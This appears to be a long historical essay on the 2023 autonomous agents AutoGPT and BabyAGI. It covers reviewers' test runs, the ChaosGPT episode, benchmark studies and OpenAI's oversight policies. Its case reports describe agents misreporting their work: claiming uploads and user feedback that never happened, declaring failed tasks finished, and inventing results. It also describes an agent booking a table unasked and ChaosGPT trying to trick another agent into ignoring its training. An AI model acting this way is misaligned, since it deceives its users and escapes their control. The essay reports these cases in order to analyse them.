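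The $12 million that Redpoint and others invested in AutoGPT is weak evidence that people were using it. He et al. note that venture capitalists look at stars when they judge whether an open-source product is viable, and Decibel's index ranks projects by stars alone. AutoGPT came first in its April edition, with AgentGPT 14th and BabyAGI 25th. If the investors were partly responding to the same star count, their investment doesn't independently confirm AutoGPT's popularity. Reworkd, the company behind AgentGPT, joined Y Combinator in summer 2023 after its own viral success, then gave up general-purpose agents as too broad and moved to collecting data from websites.

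### How fast the loop travelled

How quickly the agents spread seems to have depended on attention and hardly at all on engineering. After more than two weeks on GitHub, the code had about 600 stars. Once people noticed it, others rebuilt it within days, in AgentGPT's case in another programming language.

After the first week or so of April, Richards could not have withdrawn the program by deleting his repository, because the forks, the browser versions and LangChain's rebuilt code would have remained. But most of these copies still sent their prompts to OpenAI, and the hosted ones may have given the company more control. If a free site paid for its visitors' calls with its own API key, OpenAI could have stopped thousands of people's agents by cancelling one account.

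## Case reports: what happened when people ran them

The earliest evidence of whether AutoGPT and BabyAGI were useful comes from reviewers and hobbyists who ran them in the spring of 2023 and wrote down what happened. The better reports give the goal, the steps and the result. Stars and visitor counts show only that many people were curious about the programs.

### Four runs from start to finish

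Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware tried both programs over a couple of weeks in April and could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". In his most successful session, he asked AutoGPT to build a three-page website for Geek-in-Chief Designs, an invented web design company. The goals included a privacy policy saying that the company did not collect or sell user data. He also made stopping a goal, because he had seen how long these programs could run.

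After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, Piltch had three web pages. Their design was poor and their text was worse. The home page advertised a "team of experienced developers" he had never mentioned. The privacy policy stated that the company might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour, the opposite of what he had asked for. The model's output also included a plan to upload the pages to a web server, although Piltch had given it no login details and knew of no upload function in the program. The output at the next step referred to "our successes" with the transfer.

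Piltch took some of the blame, since he had told the program almost nothing about the company. But a human designer would have asked questions, while AutoGPT only prompted him for permission to continue. He suggested that such agents might be too autonomous to be useful. The complaint is fair, but the problem was at least partly due to an instruction in Richards's template to decide without the user's help. Anyone could have deleted that instruction. Piltch also wrote that users had no chance to intervene before the end, but in AutoGPT's default mode they could type feedback after any step.

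Feedback did not always help. Dan Corin's log *Auto-GPT*, dated 23 April 2023, describes his third attempt to get useful results from the program. He asked for help with his investments, including which stocks and funds to buy. AutoGPT searched for the state of the market, then for the best-performing stocks, and downloaded a Forbes article. It then repeatedly tried to download the same article, even after Corin told it to look for mutual funds.

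Corin started over with the same goals. The model wrote a five-point plan and chose the command `do_nothing`. He typed "find me some tickers worth investing in", and the model replied with the same five points and `do_nothing` again. He gave up on investing and asked for one simple, healthy recipe, saved to a file. The program visited the same Food Network page several times without finding a recipe, then recommended a Tuscan vegetable soup with a link that did not work. Food Network had a recipe for a similar soup at another address, so Corin could not tell whether the model had made up the link or the site had moved the page.

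The reviewer in New Atlas' *The insane promise*, who had probably last programmed in the 1980s, got AutoGPT installed by pasting the error messages into ChatGPT. Their best run was a search for singalong songs. AutoGPT picked five easy campfire songs and assembled the lyrics and chords. It swapped one song for another without reporting the change, and it put three songs in one file and the other two in separate files, but the reviewer thought this was close enough. AutoGPT then spent ten or more steps searching music websites for more songs and added nothing, so the reviewer stopped it after 94 requests to OpenAI, which had cost about 45 cents.

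The reviewer then gave the same goals to ChatGPT with a web-search extension, which almost immediately returned a list of songs with links, but none of the links worked. AutoGPT was slower and more wasteful on this task but produced the better result, because it gave its user song sheets.

*Why I Fired My AI Agent* (The New Atlantis, 2023), by computer science student Clayton O'Dell, describes asking AutoGPT to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday. According to the essay, the program researched restaurants, switched search engines when the results were poor, and then used O'Dell's email address to book a table, which O'Dell had not asked it to do. O'Dell later read the warning about continuous mode, got scared and deleted everything. AgentGPT, the browser version, produced only a list of restaurants and a suggested booking site for the same request.

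If AutoGPT booked the table, this is the clearest case in these reports of an agent exceeding its instructions in the real world. There is reason to doubt the booking, because New Atlas says AutoGPT could handle email with plugins, and O'Dell mentions neither a plugin nor a confirmation from the restaurant. The model may only have written that it had made the booking, much as it wrote that Piltch's upload had succeeded.

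### How the runs failed

Repetition was the most common complaint. Sometimes the program redid work it had finished, as with the campfire songs, and sometimes it kept failing at the same step, as with the Forbes article. A "story finder" that New Atlas set up to look for technology news got stuck almost immediately, searching Google and failing to make sense of the sites it visited. Analytics India Magazine reported complaints of loops that ran all night and produced nothing. AutoGPT's small memory could explain much of this, but a single run isn't enough to tell whether the cause was the memory, a weak model or a badly built web browser.

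Other runs drifted away from the goal. Piltch asked BabyAGI to choose and write five guides to Windows 11. It listed five topics and wrote the first guide, but then replaced the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had already covered. The guides were somewhat more detailed and accurate than AutoGPT's, but Piltch never got all five and eventually stopped the program with Ctrl+C.

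AutoGPT failed in a subtler way when planning Corin's dinner party. He wanted three appetisers, two main courses, two desserts and a shopping list. AutoGPT found an article of recipes and searched it for appetisers that were easy to prepare and could be made in advance, though Corin had asked for neither. It couldn't find this information in the article and got no further, although the page seemed to contain suitable recipes.

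Invented results were harder to spot, because the program's messages made the run appear to be going well. When Piltch asked AutoGPT for a tutorial on customising the Windows 11 Start menu, the model wrote a draft and proposed testing it on a sample group of users. Piltch wondered where it would find them but approved the step. About ten seconds later the model wrote that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received", though nobody had tested it. The text had barely changed. It still confused the Start menu with Start11, another company's product, and placed the Start button at the bottom left of the screen, although Windows 11 centres it by default.

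Will Knight of Wired asked AutoGPT to find a public figure's email address, an answer that was easier to check, and it did not find the right one.

Many runs ended before the task was done. An agent that a New Atlas reviewer set up to design a birthday card worked for ten minutes and returned the text the reviewer had supplied, plus three short bullet points about how the card might look. Another agent, set up as a social media manager, produced a bland strategy document in 20 steps and then got stuck searching Google. In these cases, the user usually lost patience and stopped the run. The New Atlas reviewer had yet to see AutoGPT finish a job and stop.

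Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental charges from OpenAI were the most immediate risk. One Reddit user complained of paying for a run that got stuck in a loop, but the sums in the detailed reports are tiny. O'Dell spent less than 20 cents in a couple of hours. These users were watching and could stop the program, so their bills are a poor guide to what an unattended run might cost.

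The low bills also suggest that many people were not mainly testing GPT-4. New Atlas's 94 requests cost about half a cent each. At GPT-4's launch price, half a cent bought roughly 160 tokens of prompt, and AutoGPT's standard instructions alone were several times as long, so most of the requests must have gone to a cheaper model. Some of the failures that readers took as evidence of how GPT-4 performs in a loop were therefore probably GPT-3.5's.

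### Reports of success

Most of the favourable reports were about market research. On 13 April a Twitter user, Sai Rahul, posted a run in which AutoGPT had to research headphones, list the pros and cons of the top five with their prices, save the analysis, and terminate. According to Lifehacker, it produced an easy-to-read text file that met the goals. The task suited the program well because it needed only web searches and a text file, and had a definite end, which the user had specified.

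Sully Omar, another Twitter user, pretended to run a shoe company and asked AutoGPT for a report on its five main competitors in waterproof shoes. The run took eight minutes and cost 10 cents, and the output included a caution that some reviews might be "biased or fake". Alan Truly reviewed the result in Digital Trends' *Auto-GPT*. He recognised three of the brands and found that the other two were well rated, but the report left out cheaper shoes, which a company planning a product would need to know about. For 10 cents, the report was a reasonable start to the research if its details were right, but Truly did not report checking them.

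Some software tasks also succeeded. When Varun Mayya asked AutoGPT to build an app, it detected that his computer lacked Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript code. It searched for instructions, downloaded and unpacked the software, and started a server while Mayya watched. In Richards's own demonstration, AutoGPT wrote tests for a short piece of code and corrected a misspelling of "radius". This took about a minute, and Truly pointed out that a person could have fixed the error in seconds. Omar got a website with a login page and a small database in about ten minutes for 50 cents, according to The Decoder.

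One user asked AutoGPT "What is life?" and let it run on GPT-3.5 for an hour. It read about 660,000 characters of articles, at a cost of about a dollar. It concluded that biology, philosophy and physics each have their own perspective, much as ChatGPT could have done in one reply.

These reports came from people with a reason to post their best runs, and some were selling something. In one tweet, James Baker promoted AutoGPT for writing podcast scripts and announced that his app would come out the next Sunday. Garrett Scott was promoting a to-do list that started an agent for every task. Joshua Browder, who ran DoNotPay, reported that AutoGPT had saved him $217.85 after he used the company's software to give it access to his bank account and email. New Atlas suspected that DoNotPay's software had done most of the work. Omar supplied two of the most widely repeated successes, the shoe report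 and the login page.

In April, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, looked for things AutoGPT had accomplished. His answer in *On AutoGPT* was "Nothing, absolutely nothing", though he immediately conceded that this was not quite fair. Some people found the program good at market research, and faster at it than using GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot directly. But most of the positive reports he found described things those services could already do, with AutoGPT perhaps saving the user some prompting. Otherwise he noticed "a surprising amount of dead silence".

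Mowshowitz relied on what other people had posted rather than testing the program systematically, and many users may have been too busy to post anything. Still, the lack of reported successes is evidence that they were uncommon, because some users would probably have posted about them. AutoGPT had tens of thousands of stars by the middle of the month, its fans were eager to share good results, and Richards's README specifically asked people to report any success with complex, real-world business tasks.

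The reviewers' failures may understate what AutoGPT could do. Most reviewers tried only a handful of tasks, which they made up for the occasion, and a skilled user might have done better with tighter goals. Nobody sampled the users, so the reports can't show how often AutoGPT failed. But failures were easy to produce, since Piltch, Corin and the New Atlas reviewer all ran into them repeatedly on ordinary requests.

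### ChaosGPT

The most famous run of AutoGPT used a modified copy called ChaosGPT. An anonymous user posted a video of it on 5 April 2023, six days after Richards released AutoGPT. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user's prompt described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its five goals were to wipe out the human race, rule the world, spread chaos, control people by manipulating them, and live for ever. The user ran it in continuous mode, so no one had to approve its actions.

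The video lasted about 25 minutes. According to Futurism, the program could browse the web, read and write files, run code, and communicate with other GPT agents. The model's first plan was to search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results, and work the weapons into its long-term strategy. It found the Tsar Bomba, the Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961, in a news article and generated a plan to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

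ChaosGPT then started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research on weapons. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* reports that the second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to searching Google by itself. By then, its only results were two tweets to an account with 19 followers. In one, ChaosGPT asked what would happen if it got hold of a Tsar Bomba, and in the other it called for eliminating human beings before they did more harm to the planet.

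The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT also ran on GPT-3.5, the second agent's model, through OpenAI's ordinary API. If so, OpenAI's training led the model to refuse a request for weapons research as the second agent but did not stop it from playing a destructive character as ChaosGPT, because the user and the scaffold had given the two agents different prompts.

A second video followed within about a week. Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* reports that the model had narrowed its focus to its more achievable goals, which meant manipulating people on Twitter. Its plan was to read the replies to its tweets, answer them, and research manipulation techniques. The plan also included concealing its aims, but the model then tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed" with the hashtag #Domination.

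In *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, Harrison Dupré quotes the model's criticism of its own plan, which included a reminder to keep its methods legal "to avoid legal complications". The reminder probably came from the line about legal complications in AutoGPT's standard prompt. The user had replaced the goals but seems to have kept that line.

ChaosGPT's main achievement was publicity, much of it from journalists. Its account had about 2,600 followers when Vice wrote about the second video and about 10,000 when Harrison Dupré did, most of them apparently there to watch or mock it. The first video got more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme.

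ChaosGPT did no known harm because, in the words of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, it lacked "both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons". Any downstream developer could have given it more tools, but only a model developer could have made the model much more intelligent. It already had internet access and could run code, which a more capable model might have put to worse use.

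The anonymous user could have stopped the agent by pressing Ctrl+C, OpenAI by cancelling the API key, or Twitter by suspending the account. The account was still posting a week after its first tweets. Security researchers also found that outsiders could misuse AutoGPT through untrusted web content, even if the user had no bad intentions.

The anonymous user chose what to put in the videos, so they are not a fair sample of ChaosGPT's behaviour, just as Omar's tweets are not a fair sample of AutoGPT's. The videos do show that someone gave an agent a destructive goal and turned off the approval step within a week of getting the chance. It is not known how many others did the same without posting a video.

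## Controlled tests of AutoGPT in 2023

When AutoGPT failed in the spring of 2023, the user usually couldn't tell whether the model or the program around it (the scaffold) was at fault. Researchers could find out by changing one and keeping the other. Five papers from that year tested AutoGPT, or a version adapted for the purpose, on tasks with a right answer. The models are long obsolete and the scores are now only of historical interest, but the comparisons give a better idea than the case reports of how much of the failure came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

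### One loop, four models

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested four models in the same AutoGPT-style loop: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude, and Vicuna, an open-weight model built on Meta's Llama. Each model had to reply in the original program's JSON format.

Yang and colleagues ran one of their two tests in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. The agent gets an instruction, such as to heat a mug and put it on the countertop. It then types actions, such as going to a cabinet or opening it, and reads a description of what happened. The instruction leaves out most of the steps, so the agent has to work out that it must first find the mug and then something to heat it with. The researchers used 134 games and allowed the language models 35 steps in each.

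The other test, WebShop, is a copy of an online shop with about 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon. The agent gets a shopping request, such as a pink two-pack of hair towels for less than $20. It can search, click on products and options, go back, and buy. A purchase counts as a success only if the product, its attributes, the chosen options and the price all match the request. GPT-4 was expensive to run, so Yang and colleagues used only the first 50 requests, with a limit of 20 steps.

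For comparison, they ran a small imitation model on each task. This kind of model learns to do only one task, by copying demonstrations of it.

| Model | ALFWorld games won (of 134) | ALFWorld success | WebShop success (50 requests) | WebShop runs that ended in a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in the loop | 65 | 48.5% | 24% | 68% |
| Claude in the loop | 11 | 8.2% | 14% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 in the loop | 10 | 7.5% | 12% | 86% |
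| Vicuna in the loop | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation model | 41 | 30.6% | 22.7% | 100% |

In ALFWorld, GPT-4 won more than six times as many games as GPT-3.5 in the same loop. It also won 24 more of the 134 games than the imitation model, even though GPT-4 was limited to 35 steps per game and the imitation model had 50. Yang and colleagues ran each language model only once, but a lead that large is very unlikely to be luck.

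GPT-4's lead was much smaller on WebShop, where it made 12 correct purchases and the imitation model averaged a little over 11. On WebShop's reward, which gives partial credit for near misses, GPT-4 scored 46 points to the imitation model's 58. This was partly because GPT-4 bought nothing in about a third of its runs, while the imitation model, allowed up to 100 steps, always bought something. Yang and colleagues argue that a real shopper may prefer no purchase to a wrong one. That's reasonable, but only 35% of the purchases GPT-4 made were correct. Their conclusion that AutoGPT with GPT-4 outperforms trained imitation models therefore holds for the household games but not for WebShop.

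Vicuna scored zero because it could not produce replies in the required format, so the test did not measure whether it could plan a purchase. Still, anyone who wanted to run such an agent without a model developer's permission could not have used Vicuna in this loop. In June 2023, a user whose OpenAI key stopped working would have lost most of the agent's ability at household tasks by switching to Claude, and all of it by switching to Vicuna.

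### What the researchers added to the loop

Yang and colleagues entered each request as AutoGPT's goal and described each possible action as a tool. The agent performed poorly when they gave it only instructions for the tools, but improved significantly when they added one to three worked examples of how to use them. They don't report the scores without the examples. AutoGPT's standard prompt gave little more than each command's name and arguments, so people who ran it at home didn't have the benefit of such examples.

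The examples also make it harder to compare the models. Yang and colleagues suspected that Claude and GPT-3.5 did badly in ALFWorld partly because they had never seen a complete game, and that more examples would have helped them. GPT-4 needed less help to fill in the missing steps. A developer building on Claude or GPT-3.5 could perhaps have made up some of the difference with a longer prompt, but the study did not test this.

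They tried another addition, which they called "additional opinions". Before each decision, the program added an action suggested by the imitation model to the prompt, with a request to treat it only as a reference. In one WebShop run, the suggestion was to go back to the search page. GPT-4 had already found a pink hair towel for $4.99, so it rejected the suggestion and clicked on the towel.

GPT-4's success rate in WebShop rose from 24% to 30% with one suggestion per step and to 32% with five. GPT-3.5's rose from 12% to 20% and then 23%, almost matching GPT-4 without suggestions. GPT-3.5 may mostly have been copying the imitation model, which scored about 23% by itself, so the gain isn't clear evidence that better software can make up for a weaker model. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 random suggestions, its success rate halved to 6%.

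In ALFWorld, the imitation model's suggestions were often repetitive and misleading. GPT-4 ignored about 85% of them and won four more games than without them. GPT-3.5 fell into the same repetition and dropped from ten wins to four. Because the effect of this scaffold change depended on the model, it's hard to rank scaffolds without naming the model.

Both tests were easier than most of what people asked of AutoGPT at home. Each WebShop page lists the buttons the agent can press, and a short set of verbs covers every action in ALFWorld. WebShop never blocks the agent for searching too often, and the agent can read every product page. The request is also precise, and the test program, not the model, decides whether the agent has met it.

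On the open web, AutoGPT had to write its own search queries, handle whatever its browser returned, judge the quality of sources, and decide when it had done enough. Corin's request for investment advice failed at the browsing step, on a Forbes article, so the quality of the advice was never tested. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their two tasks cover only a small part of what an agent might encounter in the real world. GPT-4's 48.5% is a better indication of what the loop could do under good conditions than of how often it worked for its users.

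### GPT-4 with and without AutoGPT

Yang and colleagues had no score for GPT-4 without a loop, because a model that stops after one answer can't walk through a house or a shop. A model can answer questions without a loop, however, and Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote 466 of them for *GAIA* and gave them to both GPT-4 alone and AutoGPT running on GPT-4. One team member, Craig Swift, was from AutoGPT.

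The questions are simple for people but tedious. One asks how many patients actually enrolled in a clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. The person who wrote it needed eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer, which is 90. Every question has one short correct answer, which a program checks almost character by character, so a nearly right answer gets no credit. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and five steps, Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can need any number of steps and tools.

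| System | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.7 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

AutoGPT did better than plain GPT-4 on the easiest questions and worse on the harder ones. Weighted by the number of questions, AutoGPT scored 4.7% overall and plain GPT-4 scored 4.2%, effectively a tie. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists scores for the 300 questions whose answers the GAIA team kept private, where AutoGPT got 5% and GPT-4 got 4%, a difference of three questions. Mialon and colleagues ran plain GPT-4 three times and averaged the results. They report no spread for AutoGPT, which suggests they ran it only once.

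"GAIA: A Benchmark for General AI Assistants" describes AutoGPT's results at Level 2 and "even Level 1" as disappointing compared with GPT-4 without plugins, although its table puts AutoGPT ahead at Level 1. It suggests that AutoGPT's prompt or text-generation settings may explain the results, and says that AutoGPT will need a new evaluation.

A tie with plain GPT-4 is a poor result for AutoGPT, because AutoGPT had tools that plain GPT-4 lacked and took about 40 times as long on a Level 1 question. The plugin scores suggest that GPT-4 could have made better use of tools. When the researchers chose up to three plugins for each question, or a mode that could run code and read files, GPT-4 answered about twice as many Level 1 questions as AutoGPT.

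In another example, GPT-4 was asked where a set of Vietnamese moth specimens had ended up. Without web access, it replied that it couldn't browse the internet. With ChatGPT's browsing mode, it searched once, read the title of a catalogue, and correctly answered Saint Petersburg.

The comparison with plugins isn't quite fair to AutoGPT, which had to choose its own tools. Mialon and colleagues call the plugin score an "oracle" estimate for that reason. Still, GPT-4 did better when a person picked the tools and then left it to work than when AutoGPT left everything to the model. A later agent running on Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8% of GAIA's public questions in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025).

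### GPT-4 in rival scaffolds

The other three papers compared AutoGPT with scaffolds that the researchers had built themselves. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools, first from wood, then from stone, iron and diamond. AutoGPT could not play Minecraft, so the researchers wrote their own version of AutoGPT, in which GPT-4 broke the goal into smaller goals and pursued them in a loop, with information about the game and any error messages in its prompt.

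In the Voyager paper's Minecraft tests, the researchers' version of AutoGPT made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs, but never made a diamond tool within the limit of 160 rounds of prompting. ReAct and Reflexion, two simpler loops from earlier research, did not make any tools. Voyager, the researchers' own agent, made wooden tools after an average of 6 rounds, compared with 92 for AutoGPT, and made a diamond tool in one of its three runs.

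Voyager's scaffold had three parts that this AutoGPT lacked. The first chose the next task to suit what the agent had and could do. The second used GPT-4 to check whether the last task had succeeded. The third, a skill library, stored short programs that had passed this check so that the agent could reuse them.

Wang and colleagues then emptied the agents' inventories, moved them to a new world and set them four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and AutoGPT in none. With the skill library that Voyager had built, AutoGPT succeeded in 4. Voyager succeeded in 11 without the library, so most of its advantage came from its other parts.

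Since all these agents used GPT-4 as their main model, this is strong evidence that the scaffold mattered. The model also mattered. Voyager found 5.7 times as many different items when GPT-4 wrote its code as when GPT-3.5 did.

AutoGPT's scaffold did worse in a smaller test. In *AutoGen*, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran AutoGPT in its default form, with GPT-4, on two problems from the hardest level of a collection of competition mathematics problems. It failed all three attempts at each. The model wrote code to find the answer but didn't include a command to print it, so AutoGPT ran the code and got nothing back. AutoGPT never corrected the mistake, and a user would have had to run the code manually to get the answer. Wu and colleagues' own system, in which one agent writes code and another runs it and reports the result, succeeded in five of six attempts.

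Wu and colleagues then left AutoGPT out of their larger tests, in which GPT-4 by itself solved 55% of 5,000 problems. AutoGPT may well have been worse at mathematics than the model it ran on, but two problems are too few to be sure. They had dropped BabyAGI earlier, after preliminary trials, because they judged it unsuitable for solving mathematics problems without changes.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) tested AutoGPT on Claude-1, an early version of Anthropic's model, rather than GPT-4. They used 15 machine learning tasks, such as improving a program that classifies small images. For most tasks, an agent succeeded if it beat the starting program by more than 10%. AutoGPT had 25 runs of up to 50 actions each. The researchers' own agent, also on Claude-1, had a much better success rate on five of the tasks. On the others,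 every agent that used Claude-1 scored close to zero, so the researchers could not conclude which was better. Their results suggest that a better scaffold helped on tasks the model had some chance of completing.

In all three papers the researchers were presenting an agent of their own, so they had every reason to tune it to the task and little reason to tune AutoGPT. The exact margins from 2023 are therefore less reliable than the specific faults the researchers found, such as the missing print instruction. *CORE-Bench* (2024) later took a fairer approach, adapting AutoGPT to the task and testing it beside a nearly unmodified copy, by then with GPT-4o.

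### Proposed causes of the failures

These studies can't show how much of AutoGPT's failure came from its limited context window, the most familiar explanation, because none of them changed the window's size while keeping everything else the same. Some runs of Huang and colleagues' agent ended because the prompt became too long for the model to read. AutoGPT avoided that by leaving out older messages, but the model could then no longer use them.

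Forgetting also can't explain every case of repetition. In one ALFWorld game, the imitation model, which had no long conversation to forget, had to put a pepper shaker in a drawer. It went to the same cabinet more than a dozen times in a row, put a salt shaker in a drawer, and then began going to another cabinet over and over.

A related explanation is that AutoGPT retrieved memories poorly. It chose old texts by their similarity to recent messages, not by their usefulness. It succeeded four times with Voyager's library of checked programs, which suggests that what an agent stores matters.

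More memory could even hurt performance. Huang and colleagues found that their agent did better on simpler tasks without its research log. On the image task, Claude-1 without the log could outperform GPT-4 with it. They suggest that the history distracted the model and led it to attempt bigger changes, which it failed to debug. On more complex tasks, the log generally seemed to help.

The evidence is better for a third cause, that the model judged its own work. Yang and colleagues report how many ALFWorld games each agent completed and how many it won. For the language models, a completed game appears to be one that the model declared finished. GPT-3.5 completed 87% of its games and won 7.5%, and Claude completed 79% and won 8.2%. When either model declared a game finished, it was wrong about nine times out of ten.

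GPT-4 was a much better judge. It had 58% completed and 48.5% won, which would make it wrong about one time in six. Yang and colleagues also report a precision for GPT-4 that doesn't fit these numbers and would make it wrong more than one time in three. Either error rate is a serious problem for a program like AutoGPT, because the model alone decided when to stop.

Huang and colleagues found a similar fault. In one run, the model's output described an accuracy of 26.35% as a 10% improvement over the starting program, although the starting program's accuracy, 51.80%, was listed just above. About 20% of the runs with Claude-1 on the image task failed because the model made up a result or presented something unchecked as fact. GPT-4 avoided this problem on that task, but its runs failed more often because of a bad plan, usually made in the first few steps and hard to recover from.

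A model can be a useful judge if the scaffold gives it evidence of what the agent has done. Voyager checked the agent's work with another call to GPT-4, and the prompt included the agent's inventory and surroundings, so the model could tell whether the agent now had, for example, an iron pickaxe. The check sometimes went wrong, as when it didn't recognise spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. But when Wang and colleagues removed it, the number of different items the agent found fell by 73%. In AutoGPT, by contrast, the model wrote its criticism before the program ran the command.

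### How small errors add up

The fourth explanation is arithmetic. A task with many steps gives an agent many chances to fail, so an agent that is good at single steps can be bad at whole tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the task needs *n* steps in a row, the chance of completing it is

*P* = *p*ⁿ.

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will complete a 20-step task 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36) and a 50-step task 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete the 50-step task 61% of the time.

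By the same formula, small differences in models' accuracy per action become large differences in their success rates. Suppose, for illustration, that every ALFWorld game took ten actions. GPT-4's success rate of 48.5% would mean it got 93% of its actions right, and GPT-3.5's 7.5% would mean it got 77% right. This gap between accuracy per action and success rate may be why AutoGPT looked promising to people who watched a few steps, while those who waited for the result found it useless.

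The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, although finding a fact on the web is harder than saving it to a file. It also assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake at step 3 does not affect the chance of one at step 4. In practice, a bad early plan can spoil everything after it. Finally, it assumes that every step is necessary and that a single error ruins the task. Entering a wrong figure in a sum does ruin a GAIA task whose answer must match exactly, but opening the wrong cabinet in ALFWorld only uses up one of 35 steps.

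If the agent can notice an error and try again, the result changes a great deal. Let *d* be the chance that it notices a failed step, and allow one retry with the same reliability as the first attempt. The chance of getting through a step is then

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*.

With *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.8, this gives 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988. The agent completes the 20-step task 79% of the time instead of 36%, and the 50-step task 55% of the time instead of 8%. This adds only about two steps to a 50-step run. Noticing four out of five errors helps nearly as much here as raising every step's reliability from 95% to 99%.

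A model developer can raise *p* by training a better model, which may also be better at noticing its mistakes. A downstream developer can raise *d* by returning clear error messages or checking the results with ordinary code. Wu and colleagues took a similar approach in ALFWorld with GPT-3.5. When their system began to repeat an error, an extra agent reminded it of basic facts, such as the need to find and pick up an object before examining it. This improved performance on the 134 games by 15% on average, with no change to the model.

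AutoGPT's loop continued after an error, but a retry helps only if it differs from the first attempt. In the mathematics test, GPT-4 left out the print instruction every time, and the program returned no message about the omission. With the same model, the same prompt and no new information, a retry had almost no chance of succeeding, so the formula for independent attempts did not apply.

Retries also help less as they accumulate. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) measured this in TaskWeaver, a later agent that writes and runs code. TaskWeaver completed no tasks in its first two rounds, improved quickly between the third and the tenth, and gained little after that. An AutoGPT run in continuous mode could continue long past the point where another attempt was likely to help.

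## What OpenAI and the programs' makers said and did

AutoGPT and BabyAGI ran on their users' own computers, but the model that chose each action usually ran on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could therefore have slowed or stopped the programs by keeping people on the GPT-4 waitlist, cancelling their API keys, forbidding autonomous loops in its usage policies, tightening its rate limits, raising its prices or withdrawing the model. In 2021 it had cut off a hobbyist whose chatbot could only produce text, but there appears to be no public record that it used any of these measures against AutoGPT, BabyAGI or their copies in 2023.

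### The review that OpenAI dropped

When OpenAI launched its API in 2020, developers had to pass a review before their applications could go live. OpenAI asked how open-ended and how risky an application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It was most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. OpenAI looked more favourably on applications that had "a human in the loop", content filters or length limits, but it did not require human oversight in every case.

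OpenAI also said it was selling access to its models instead of publishing them partly so that it could respond to misuse. It could not predict what people would build, so it thought it safer to keep the ability to change or end their access.

OpenAI's written rules for reviewing applications were strict. Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, told developers that OpenAI had to approve every application before it went live. According to Packt's *Going live*, an extract from the same book, an application was live if it served the model's output to more than five people, and a developer who launched one without approval could lose the API key immediately and without warning.

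AutoGPT might have escaped this rule, because users ran their own copies with their own API keys and Richards was not serving output to anyone. But AgentGPT, the browser version with a reported 100,000 daily users, would have needed approval, and its makers would have had to explain how they would control a program that accepted any goal.

OpenAI enforced its rules against at least one hobbyist, the game designer Jason Rohrer. He had used GPT-3 to make a friendly chatbot called Samantha, and he let other people make their own chatbots, including one man who modelled his on his dead fiancée. Gadgets 360 (2021) reported that OpenAI told Rohrer to dilute the project or shut it down, and asked him to add an automated monitoring tool. He refused to add it and lost his access. Rohrer then claimed on Twitter that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the word "Samantha" and closing the accounts that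 matched. If he was right, OpenAI could have found AutoGPT's users by searching for the program's distinctive prompt.

*Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the risks behind the company's old chatbot rules, including physical damage from a system that connects the API to machinery.

OpenAI relaxed these controls in stages. In November 2021 it dropped the waitlist for GPT-3 but kept the review (OpenAI, 2021). According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), from 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, and from 9 November they no longer had to register it. OpenAI would instead monitor for violations by both automated and manual means. In *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, from 1 March 2023, OpenAI listed the end of pre-launch review among changes made after customer feedback,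 and said better automated monitoring had made it possible.

OpenAI had ended the review about five months before Richards and Nakajima published their code. It did not do so to make way for agents, which hardly anyone was building with its models in 2022. But the review was the only procedure in which an OpenAI employee would have asked a developer, before launch, how much the program could do on its own.

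### The levers that were left

The GPT-4 waitlist kept some people from running AutoGPT on the better model, at least for a while, though those still waiting in April could run it on GPT-3.5. OpenAI described the waitlist as a way to balance capacity with demand, and there is no sign that the company screened applicants for what they meant to build. OpenAI widened access as the programs spread. In July, after requests from millions of developers, its *GPT-4 API general availability* extended access to every existing API customer with a history of successful payments.

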